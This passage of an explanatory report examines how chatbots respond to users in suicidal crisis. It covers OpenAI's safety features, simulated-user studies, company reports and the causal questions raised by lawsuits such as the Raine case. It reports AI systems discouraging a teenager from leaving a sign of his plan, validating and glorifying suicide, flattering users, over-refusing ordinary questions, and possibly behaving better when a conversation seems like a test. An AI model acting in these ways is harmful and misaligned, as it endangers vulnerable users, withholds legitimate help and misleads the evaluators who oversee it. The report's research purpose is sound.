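Routing intrudes on privacy less than the other changes because nobody else learns what the user wrote. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when the system detected acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through the context before answering. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025, the company said it was rerouting sensitive chats. A user attached to one model's manner may notice the change, however, and feel dismissed.

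Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who have not given their real age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes an early rollout in which ChatGPT applies its under-18 rules whenever a user's age is uncertain. Those rules call for extra care with self-harm, romantic role-play and requests to keep dangerous behaviour secret. Adults wrongly labelled as teenagers lose some freedom and may have to prove their age. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the extra protection is lost without anyone knowing. Better prediction might not have helped Adam much, because ChatGPT's memory allegedly already recorded that he was 16.

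Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's if the teenager is at least 13, turn off features such as memory, and receive alerts about acute distress. The Raine lawyers objected that the controls were optional and that a Washington Post reporter got past them within minutes. They also wrote that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, whereas OpenAI says parents receive safety notifications. Both statements may be true, since a teenager can discuss suicide without the system detecting acute distress.

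Outside evaluations in October 2026 found problems with ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, tested the teenage version extensively and found failures in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on missing alerts, as OpenAI released its own first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Failures in tests do not show how often real families miss an alert, but unreliable alerts can also do harm, because parents who trust them may take silence to mean that their child is safe.

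Adults gained a similar option in May 2026. A user can name another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert. The alert gives only the general reason for concern and doesn't quote the chat. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact may not realise how urgent the situation is.

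ChatGPT's crisis feature works best for people who set it up before a crisis. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warns that someone already in crisis may struggle to do so. They would need to find the setting, choose a person and wait for an answer, perhaps in the middle of the night.

Emergency referral has changed less. In August 2025 OpenAI said it planned to offer one-click access to emergency services and was considering a network of therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT. Under the process OpenAI described in May 2026, ChatGPT may encourage the user to call emergency services, but reviewers send their alert to the user's trusted contact. An adult who has not named a trusted contact still has to call emergency services themselves.

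## What tests with simulated users in crisis have found

Researchers can't ethically send a suicidal person to a chatbot to see how it answers, so they write the user's messages themselves or have another model write them, and then judge the replies. They can keep the simulated user the same and change only the chatbot to compare how different chatbots respond, which isn't possible with a transcript from a lawsuit.

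### Thirty questions, asked a hundred times each

On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a test led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated how risky it would be to answer each one, as McBain explains in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024 and asked each model every question 100 times, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Two researchers from the team then sorted the 9,000 replies by whether they gave the specific information requested, PsyPost reports.

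A chatbot can safely give a direct answer when someone asks which US state has the highest suicide rate, but not when they ask how to carry out an attempt. A chatbot that handled these questions well would therefore directly answer nearly all of the lowest-risk ones and none of the highest-risk ones.

The results were mostly good at the extremes. None of the three models directly answered any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made little difference. ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78 percent of the time and to low-risk questions 73 percent of the time. Yet it tended to avoid direct answers about getting help, even when asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online. A trained responder would generally answer questions about getting help directly and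 avoid direct answers to high-risk questions.

Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* that the odds of a direct answer were 2.01 times as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, and 0.09 times as high for Gemini as for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT answered half of a set of questions directly, Claude would answer about 67 percent and Gemini about 8 percent. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics, and McBain told the Associated Press that Google might have "gone overboard".

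The same review describes a test with vignettes about military veterans in which chatbots rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Making a chatbot more cautious across the board can't fix errors in both directions.

McBain's team asked each question on its own and did not rate the quality of the replies (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam AItman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old into*). McBain thinks the sequence matters more. He argues that if someone mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks two questions about a method, a chatbot should respond differently than it would to any one of the questions alone.

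### The same questions on newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the 30 questions to three later OpenAI models.

| Model | Direct answers, high-risk questions | Direct answers, very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (McBain's test) | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 gave far fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than the 2024 model, but GPT-5.1 gave them at about the 2024 rate, so a newer model is not automatically safer. The clinicians had rated only five questions as high risk, so a change on one or two of them moves the average a lot.

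Nearly all of GPT-5.1's 14 percent came from a single question, which it answered directly in 81 percent of runs and deflected or refused in the rest. The user and the wording were the same in every run. The replies differed because a chatbot generates its words partly at random, so one reply is a poor guide to what it usually does.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the team tested the company's mental health chatbot, Ash, alongside the OpenAI models. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but it also directly answered only about 5 percent of the very-low-risk ones. This looks more like Gemini's avoidance of the whole subject in 2024 than good judgement about risk.

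Both teams accessed the models through services for software developers rather than the ChatGPT app, so their results describe the models more than the finished product. In the app, a separate classifier might have blocked some of the answers.

### Chatbots and teenagers in crisis

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use, and gave every chatbot the same prompts. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each.

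| Paediatricians' rating | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Named a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |

These figures combine the three situations, but the ratings were similar in each. The companions also did worse on empathy, so their makers can't easily argue that they traded some safety for warmth. Only 7 of the 15 companions had a published policy on self-harm, whereas all 10 assistants had one.

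Chatbots have more trouble with indirect wording. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small test in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers with ten therapy and companion chatbots. Every chatbot responded at once to explicit talk of suicide. But when a researcher posing as a depressed girl used a euphemism for dying, three of the ten missed its meaning and supported the girl's plan.

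*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of tests with young users, finds that chatbots now respond much better to plain statements and that most now offer crisis resources. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful content 44 percent of the time. Both results can be true because one reply can contain a helpline number and something dangerous, as Adam Raine's family says some of the replies he received did.

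### Twenty-turn conversations on six products

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that most closely resembles the circumstances of the deaths. The researchers, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. They wrote six personas, including a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow, and gave each two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A Google model, Gemma 3, played the user for 20 turns, and the researchers kept ten conversations for every combination, 960 in all.

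Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief, glorifying suicide or drawing the user away from other people. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances of these behaviours. A single reply could count more than once.

| Product | Five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
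| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika (a companion app) | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

In this test, the choice of product mattered far more than the character definition. The three Character.AI characters, which ran on the same model, differed by only 7.5 percentage points, while products differed by as much as 82.5. A friendly or professional character offered little protection. Once the user had a plan, the best-friend character averaged 21.2 harmful instances per conversation, up from 10.6.

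When simulated users disclosed a plan, the share of conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3 to 10 percent with GPT-5.5 but rose from 65 to 100 percent with Grok. Some of Grok's increase may come from the judging model, which may detect harm more readily when the user is explicit, but that would not explain why GPT-5.5 improved.

Grok fully recognised the danger in 85 percent of its conversations and still gave many harmful replies, so recognising a crisis was not enough to make a chatbot safe. When users had no plan, the companion apps were far less likely than the general assistants to refer them to crisis help (5.4 against 82.9 percent). Once the user had a plan, 71 percent of companion-app conversations included at least one reply that glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave harmful information about methods.

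Even the safest products, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues call these "isolated miscalibrations", which is fair in comparison with Grok. But for the user, one reply at the wrong moment, like the one telling Adam not to leave out a sign of his plan, may matter more than twenty good ones.

The numbers depend heavily on the judge, GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. No second model checked its labels. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the judge's labels. Only four of them accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when the user had a plan. The researchers revised their definitions afterwards. Disagreement over one category could change the exact percentages but is unlikely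 to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Character.AI.

Gemma, playing the persona, wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last one, so a poor early reply could lead to a darker conversation. This made the test more realistic, but the chatbots soon stopped receiving the same messages.

*SimAI* (2026), a smaller comparison, produced a similar order among some older models. It used 42 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people vulnerable to psychosis. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the ChatGPT lawsuits, had the highest risk score, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, and Gemini 3 Pro fell between them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so its age may explain some of the difference.

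### A benchmark that clinicians helped to write

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot follows current advice on suicide prevention. Most of the team work for the mental health company Spring Health, and they built the test with practising clinicians. A model plays 100 personas, including ten at no risk to check for false alarms. The team recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona.

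A second model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation. They cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, gave suitable support and was open about its limits as an AI. The chatbot loses marks for validating too much and for sounding cold or robotic. These questions reflect what a trained responder does more closely than McBain's measure, which counts both a bare refusal and a caring question as indirect responses.

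*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found that clinicians who rated the same conversations with these questions agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.77 after allowing for chance. The judging model agreed with the clinicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other. The paper notes that clinicians have been much less consistent in other recent benchmarks. Breaking a judgement into narrow questions seems to make ratings more consistent, although agreement on the answers does not prove that the questions are the right ones.

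Anyone can download VERA-MH, including its 100 personas, so outsiders can check it. The test generates new conversations each time, so a model cannot simply memorise the answers. Belli and colleagues still warn that companies could publish only their best results or tune their systems to the personas. Such tuning could improve a model's results on the test without making it safer for other users.

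Other benchmarks have become too easy. When Stamatis and colleagues ran two older tests of whether models refuse plainly dangerous requests, all the GPT-5 models scored close to 100 percent, possibly in part because they had been trained on similar examples. GPT-5.1 passed those tests but still answered most of the high-risk questions in McBain's set, so a near-perfect score on extreme requests is weak evidence of how a model will handle slightly less extreme ones.

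### What the companies report

OpenAI published its most detailed figures in October 2025. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 replied as OpenAI intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The score on a separate OpenAI benchmark for messages that express an intention to self-harm rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent.

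OpenAI defined compliance in guides that described good and bad replies. It asked outside mental health experts to review the guides and used automated graders to apply them. In the benchmark, a reply passes unless it is unsafe under OpenAI's policy. A safe reply could therefore pass even if it was useless or never asked whether the person was suicidal. However, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so its failure rates are higher than ordinary users would experience.

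OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations, where its safeguards had been weakest, compared with 91 percent in its main test. The company used a different set of conversations for each figure, so the comparison doesn't show that length no longer weakens the safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI also didn't explain whether it counted reliability per reply or per conversation.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it had started using long simulated conversations about mental health in its testing. That September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and followed the limits for under-18s more consistently. Failures of these kinds matter most in the lawsuits.

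Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show less steady progress. When it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed "some regressions" in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to its app's system prompt had largely dealt with them. In July 2026, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor on tests that included user wellbeing. According to the September card for Mythos 5.1, that model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, although this result covers many kinds of harm. Anthropic again found that the app's system prompt helped.

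Anthropic also runs tests without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. A fix in the system prompt protects people who use Anthropic's app, but another company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model would have to write its own.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the model most reluctant to answer in McBain's study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a middling record in the Singapore test. This contrast suggests that ranking a company's chatbots by their willingness to refuse would be misleading. It doesn't show that Gemini got worse, because the studies measured different things.

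### How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers can write the user's side in advance or let a model improvise it, and each approach has a drawback. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on reported cases, including one that closely resembles Juliana Peralta's, and sends every model the same prepared messages. This makes the comparison fair, but the simulated user's messages stay the same even when a chatbot's reply might have persuaded a real person to call their sister.

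Simulated users that improvise can react to what the chatbot says, though not always as intended. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that even after improvements, clinicians found that the users matched their instructions on how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts less than half the time. Most of the mismatches were small, but a test of whether chatbots notice hints is less useful if the simulated person hints too much or too little.

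Changes over time are harder to simulate. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 personas whose distress rises at different speeds over 16 turns, but acknowledges that real distress can go up and down within a short period. VERA-MH tests each conversation without memory of earlier ones. Adam Raine and Alice Carrier used ChatGPT for months, and it had a record of what they had told it, so a single simulated chat may understate the risk to someone like them.

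A model may also behave differently if the conversation seems like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses this problem in its alignment section and warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The warning is not specifically about self-harm, but a simulated user who is oddly polite and reveals every risk factor in five messages could easily give a test away. The model might then give better replies than it would give a real person.

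Real conversations avoid these problems. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 sessions with the mental health app Ash, using a model to pick out possible mentions of suicide or self-injury. Ash's safety classifier missed 80 sessions in which clinicians confirmed that the mentions were genuine. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them but not in the other three, which involved self-injury rather than suicide. This is good evidence that two safeguards can catch each other's mistakes. However, the clinicians read only the sessions the model picked out, so there may have been more failures. People who choose a mental health app may also speak more openly than people who use ChatGPT for homework.

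None of these tests measured whether safer replies prevent deaths. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3 percent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but those students may still be right, even though a later version of Replika did badly in the Singapore test. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric outpatients like those Brown and colleagues followed, so a trial comparing two versions of a chatbot would need many thousands of high-risk users to detect a difference in deaths.

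## What individual deaths can show about a model's disposition

Tests with simulated users cover only the chatbot's replies, whereas the lawsuits work backwards from a death. Adam Raine's parents blame ChatGPT's design both for what it wrote and for his death. Evidence that the design led ChatGPT to write what it did may be of little use in showing why he died.

### What caused the reply and what caused the death

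On March 27, 2025, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in view so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. An investigator trying to explain this reply would ask whether ChatGPT would have given it to someone who had expressed himself differently, and whether another model would have given it to Adam. Explaining his death would mean asking whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had told him to wake his parents.

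A company can be right about whether its model contributed to a death but wrong about how the model tends to behave, or vice versa. Adam might have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, even if the model was inclined to give that reply to many teenagers. OpenAI would then have released a dangerous product that did not cause his death. In another case, a user might work hard to get past a good safeguard and receive a reply that the model almost never gives, and that reply might end their hesitation. The reply would then have contributed to the death, even though the user's steering produced it.

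OpenAI's main claim in its court answer is that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its fallback claim, about misuse, depends largely on what led ChatGPT to give the harmful replies. Proving that Adam steered ChatGPT into every one of them would not show that they had no effect on him.

### Disposition as a probability

A model's disposition is how likely it is to give a certain kind of reply in a certain context:

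P(kind of reply | context, model)

The context is all the text the model receives, including stored memories and hidden instructions. It may need to cover a long period, because *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift into a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

Liao and colleagues argue that a test should check whether a reply enables harm, because a test that checked only for coldness would pass many dangerous replies. In several of the conversations they describe in detail, the harmful replies were warm rather than hostile.

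A transcript shows one of the many replies the model could have given, and those can differ widely, as GPT-5.1's answers to the same question did. Lawsuits make it harder to judge what is typical, because the worst replies are the most likely to reach a lawyer. If a model gave a terrible reply in one of every 100,000 conversations about suicide, a million such conversations would still produce ten terrible replies, which would prove that the model could write them but not that it usually did.

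Similar replies to different people are better evidence of a model's disposition than repeated replies to one person, because each reply in one person's chats becomes part of the input for the next. For example, ChatGPT offered Adam a space where someone would finally see him, and it offered to be the person Alice Carrier needed beside her.

### Two comparisons that isolate the disposition

Researchers can measure the model's part in a conversation by giving several models the same script. Liao and colleagues did this for the opening of a conversation, giving four general assistants the same disclosure from a simulated teenage girl. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked her directly about suicidal intent in their first response, and the researchers give this as a reason these two did less harm later. Because the girl's opening words were identical, her steering cannot explain the difference in those first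 responses.

An investigator could replay the transcript of a real case up to the disputed reply, as in the test for training on user approval, but with several companies' models. This would compare the models fairly at that point, but it might understate the difference between them. Every model would continue from weeks of the original model's replies, and a more careful model might never have let the conversation reach that point.

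The other comparison keeps the model the same and changes what the user writes. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), mental health practitioners helped to assess one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b. Its performance depended on which risk factors a user expressed, and it seemed to withdraw as users disclosed more of them, so ordinary disclosure was enough to change its replies. Adam's parents describe the opposite change, saying that ChatGPT drew closer to him.

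Applying this comparison to a lawsuit requires deciding what the conversation would look like without the steering. Suppose a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts for weeks and then gives a false purpose for a dangerous request. Deleting only the false purpose would show whether the workaround mattered. Deleting the disclosures and keeping the request would show whether the disclosures affected the model's response. If the model answered just as readily with them as without them, it failed to use the best evidence it had of what the user meant.

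### Why shares of blame have no unique answer

Suppose a woman named Dana asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister about her suicidal thoughts. The harmful reply would advise her to keep them to herself. Dana might ask without any lead-up, or she might first spend the evening insisting to the chatbot that her sister makes everything worse. The table gives made-up probabilities of the harmful reply.

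| | Dana simply asks | Dana argues against telling her sister |
|---|---|---|
| More careful model | 1% | 5% |
| More agreeable model | 10% | 60% |

In the actual conversation, Dana argued with the agreeable model, so the chance was 60 percent, which is 59 percentage points above the lowest figure in the table. Counting the steering first attributes 4 of those points to the steering and 55, or 93 percent of the increase, to the model. Counting the model first attributes only 9 points, or 15 percent, to the model and 50 to the steering.

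The table gives no reason to prefer either order. Averaging the two gives the model 54 percent, but averaging is a convention. Measuring the increases as ratios instead of points gives the model between 56 and 61 percent, depending on the order. The shares vary because Dana's arguing has more effect on the agreeable model. A jury may still divide fault by percentage, but its percentages would be a judgment of conduct rather than a measurement.

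Some narrower questions have definite answers. If Dana had argued the same way with the careful model instead of the agreeable one, the chance would have been 5 percent rather than 60. If Dana had simply asked the agreeable model without arguing, it would have been 10 percent. Both statements are true, so a company that proves the second has not refuted the first.

The same example shows how far the reply and the death can come apart. Suppose Dana's chance of attempting suicide that night is 2 percent after the harmful reply and 1 percent after a good one. If she argues, her overall chance is:

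- With the agreeable model: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 1% = 1.6%
- With the careful model: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05%

The agreeable model is 12 times as likely to give the harmful reply, but it raises the chance of an attempt by only about half. If Dana attempted suicide after the harmful reply, there would be about an even chance that she would have done so anyway, assuming the reply never prevents an attempt. Her transcript could look the same in either case.

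### How many users would die without any effect from ChatGPT

When OpenAI published its 0.15 percent estimate in October 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* therefore put the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent at about 1.2 million a week. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people in every 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, according to UN News (2025). If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, the number of deaths in a year would be:

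800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 71,200

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, about 1,370 people a week who had used it for any purpose would die by suicide. Sam Altman's rough figure of 1,500 a week is similar, but he was describing people who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

The 0.15 percent estimate implies that about 1.2 million people have an explicit conversation of this kind in any week. The table shows how many deaths a year would occur in the same week as such a conversation if the conversations had no effect.

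| Risk in that week, compared with the world rate | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 107 |
| 10 times as high | 1,068 |
| 50 times as high | 5,340 |

The first row is almost certainly too low, because people who talk about planning suicide are at higher risk than average. Among the psychiatric outpatients Brown and colleagues followed, the yearly suicide rate was roughly eight or nine times the world rate, assuming an average follow-up of ten years. Someone who has just described a plan may be in more danger than a typical outpatient.

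These figures assume that the number of users stays constant through the year and that users resemble the world's population. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) points out that the WHO rate is age-standardised, or adjusted to a standard mix of ages. ChatGPT's users may have a different mix. The WHO's rate for the Eastern Mediterranean, 4.0 per 100,000, would give 32,000 deaths among all users, and its rate for Africa, 11.5 per 100,000, would give 92,000.

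The 0.15 percent is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate may change significantly as its methods improve. If half of the 1.2 million people were flagged by mistake, the numbers in the table would halve.

None of these changes would bring the total for all users close to zero. By December 2026, the California proceeding included 33 suits, not all of them over a death. Even if a chatbot with this many users were harmless, far more than 33 people would have talked to it about suicide and then died. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over half of US adults surveyed have used chatbots like ChatGPT. If users are at average risk, roughly half of the adults who die by suicide will have used one.

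The small number of lawsuits does not show that harm is rare, however. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, about 700 more people would die each year, and most of their families might never read the chats. World statistics are too imprecise to reveal an increase of that size, or an equal decrease if a chatbot prevented suicides. The WHO estimates 727,000 suicides in 2021, while *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* gives 746,000, with a range from 692,000 to 800,000. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that 97 countries, with about 61 percent of the world's suicides, lack good enough death records, so their figures come from modelling.

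### What transcripts add to the counts

Unlike a count, a transcript shows the order of events. Adam wrote that he wanted to be stopped and proposed leaving a sign for someone to see, and ChatGPT's reply discouraged him from leaving it. This is a specific way a reply could have contributed to a death, and investigators could check parts of it, such as whether he followed the advice and whether anyone was likely to have seen the sign.

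Transcripts are less useful for identifying which reply changed what a user did. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. If Adam's or Alice's logs are similar, a flattering reply just before a crisis probably reflects how ChatGPT usually treated them. They would have received many like it on days without a crisis, so it is weak evidence that that reply changed what they did.

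The cases that become public are also an unusual selection. Families and users have little reason to sue when the chats contain nothing alarming or the chatbot helped. Lawyers then choose which excerpts from the chats to quote. OpenAI argues that initial filings often omit "many factors and circumstances". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the ellipses in the Raine complaint and the misleading opening of the Carrier complaint support the point. Sealing the full logs prevents outsiders from correcting for the selection.

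Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 reported a death by suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. The researchers had no figure for the total number of users, so they warn against reading their percentages as rates of harm.

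*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. More than half of the people who reported harm they had experienced had a psychiatric diagnosis, but relatives or others reported all four deaths, using a form that did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The survey was therefore least likely to record earlier risk in the cases that ended in death.

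A user's earlier risk is hard to separate from a chatbot's effect because distress can lead people to chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large longitudinal study of young people in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. So people who confide in chatbots would have a higher suicide rate than other users even if every reply were excellent.

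### Evidence of benefit

Some users believe a chatbot saved their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), the survey of Replika users mentioned earlier, covered 1,006 students, all adults who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, although the survey had not asked about this. One thought it had been "solely responsible" for this on at least one occasion.

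The true number could be higher, since others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But the survey could only reach living people who still used Replika, so it missed anyone who had died or had given up on the app after a bad reply. Maples and colleagues warn about this selection bias. The students' accounts have the same weakness as the families', because neither group can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

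The survey is also out of date. When the students answered in late 2021, Replika combined a language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to a crisis line. Some of the benefit may have come from those scripts and referrals, so the result does not necessarily apply to a current companion app that lacks them.

### The 2025 trial of chatbot use and loneliness

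Random assignment is the usual way to deal with earlier risk, because it spreads vulnerable people evenly between groups. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. They asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, so the study had no group assigned to go without the chatbot, which is the comparison that matters most here.

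On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers note that holidays or the season could account for both changes. The heaviest users had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and dependence, but heavy use may not have caused them, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum instead of being randomly assigned an amount.

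The differences between the assigned groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned to personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Adjusting for time may have distorted these results, because being assigned a voice itself led people to talk for longer.

Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Adam allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. The trial therefore provides some evidence about light use by ordinary adults but very little about someone like him. Suicide was also not among its main outcomes.

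### Population studies from 2026

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of generative AI had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 20 percent of other people were that depressed, about 25 percent of daily users would be. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so the depression could have come first.

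In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a trial using survey data. They compared people who used AI several times a week or more with people who used it less, and measured depression again later. On a 27-point scale, the frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than the others', with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The study found no sign that frequent use made people more depressed on average.

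An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 5 percent of frequent users had worsened by 10 points and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.5, still inside that interval. Perlis and colleagues write that they cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset", as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*. Only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and people in crisis may have been among the least likely to return. The study also counted any use of AI, including for work and school, and ended in January 2025, before most of the conversations in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

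Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse. Delusions were the most common problem, and some cases involved suicidal thoughts. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them. The researchers could find only what staff had written down, so 38 is probably an undercount. They also emphasise that the records do not prove that chatbots made the patients worse.

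*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is evidence about replies rather than deaths, and without the chats nobody can tell what the adolescents had written first or whether they all meant the same thing by "encouraged". But if even a small fraction of these reports are accurate, the harmful replies in the lawsuits are not isolated cases.

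Changes to a model could provide a stronger test, because the date of an update doesn't depend on how distressed users are. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms with a reported date began between April and September 2025, and they note that OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT and expanded its memory that April. But fewer than half of the reports included a date, ChatGPT's audience was growing, and the support group began collecting reports in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events most easily.

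Later that year OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut by 65 percent the rate at which replies in actual use fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. If such replies contribute to deaths, a drop that large should have prevented some. To test this, researchers would need to link chat records to deaths and hospital visits, with users' consent, and compare people who received the new model early with similar people who received it late. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for research that tracks young users' outcomes over time, because chatbots' effect on their suicide risk is still unknown.

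## Whether self-directed harm by a distressed user is misuse

Better records of outcomes would show how much harm chatbots do, but they could not settle whether it is misuse when the user steering a conversation is also the person harmed. OpenAI calls this misuse in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, and the courts will judge that defence by legal rules. AI researchers mostly use the word for something closer to an attack.

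### What the definitions require

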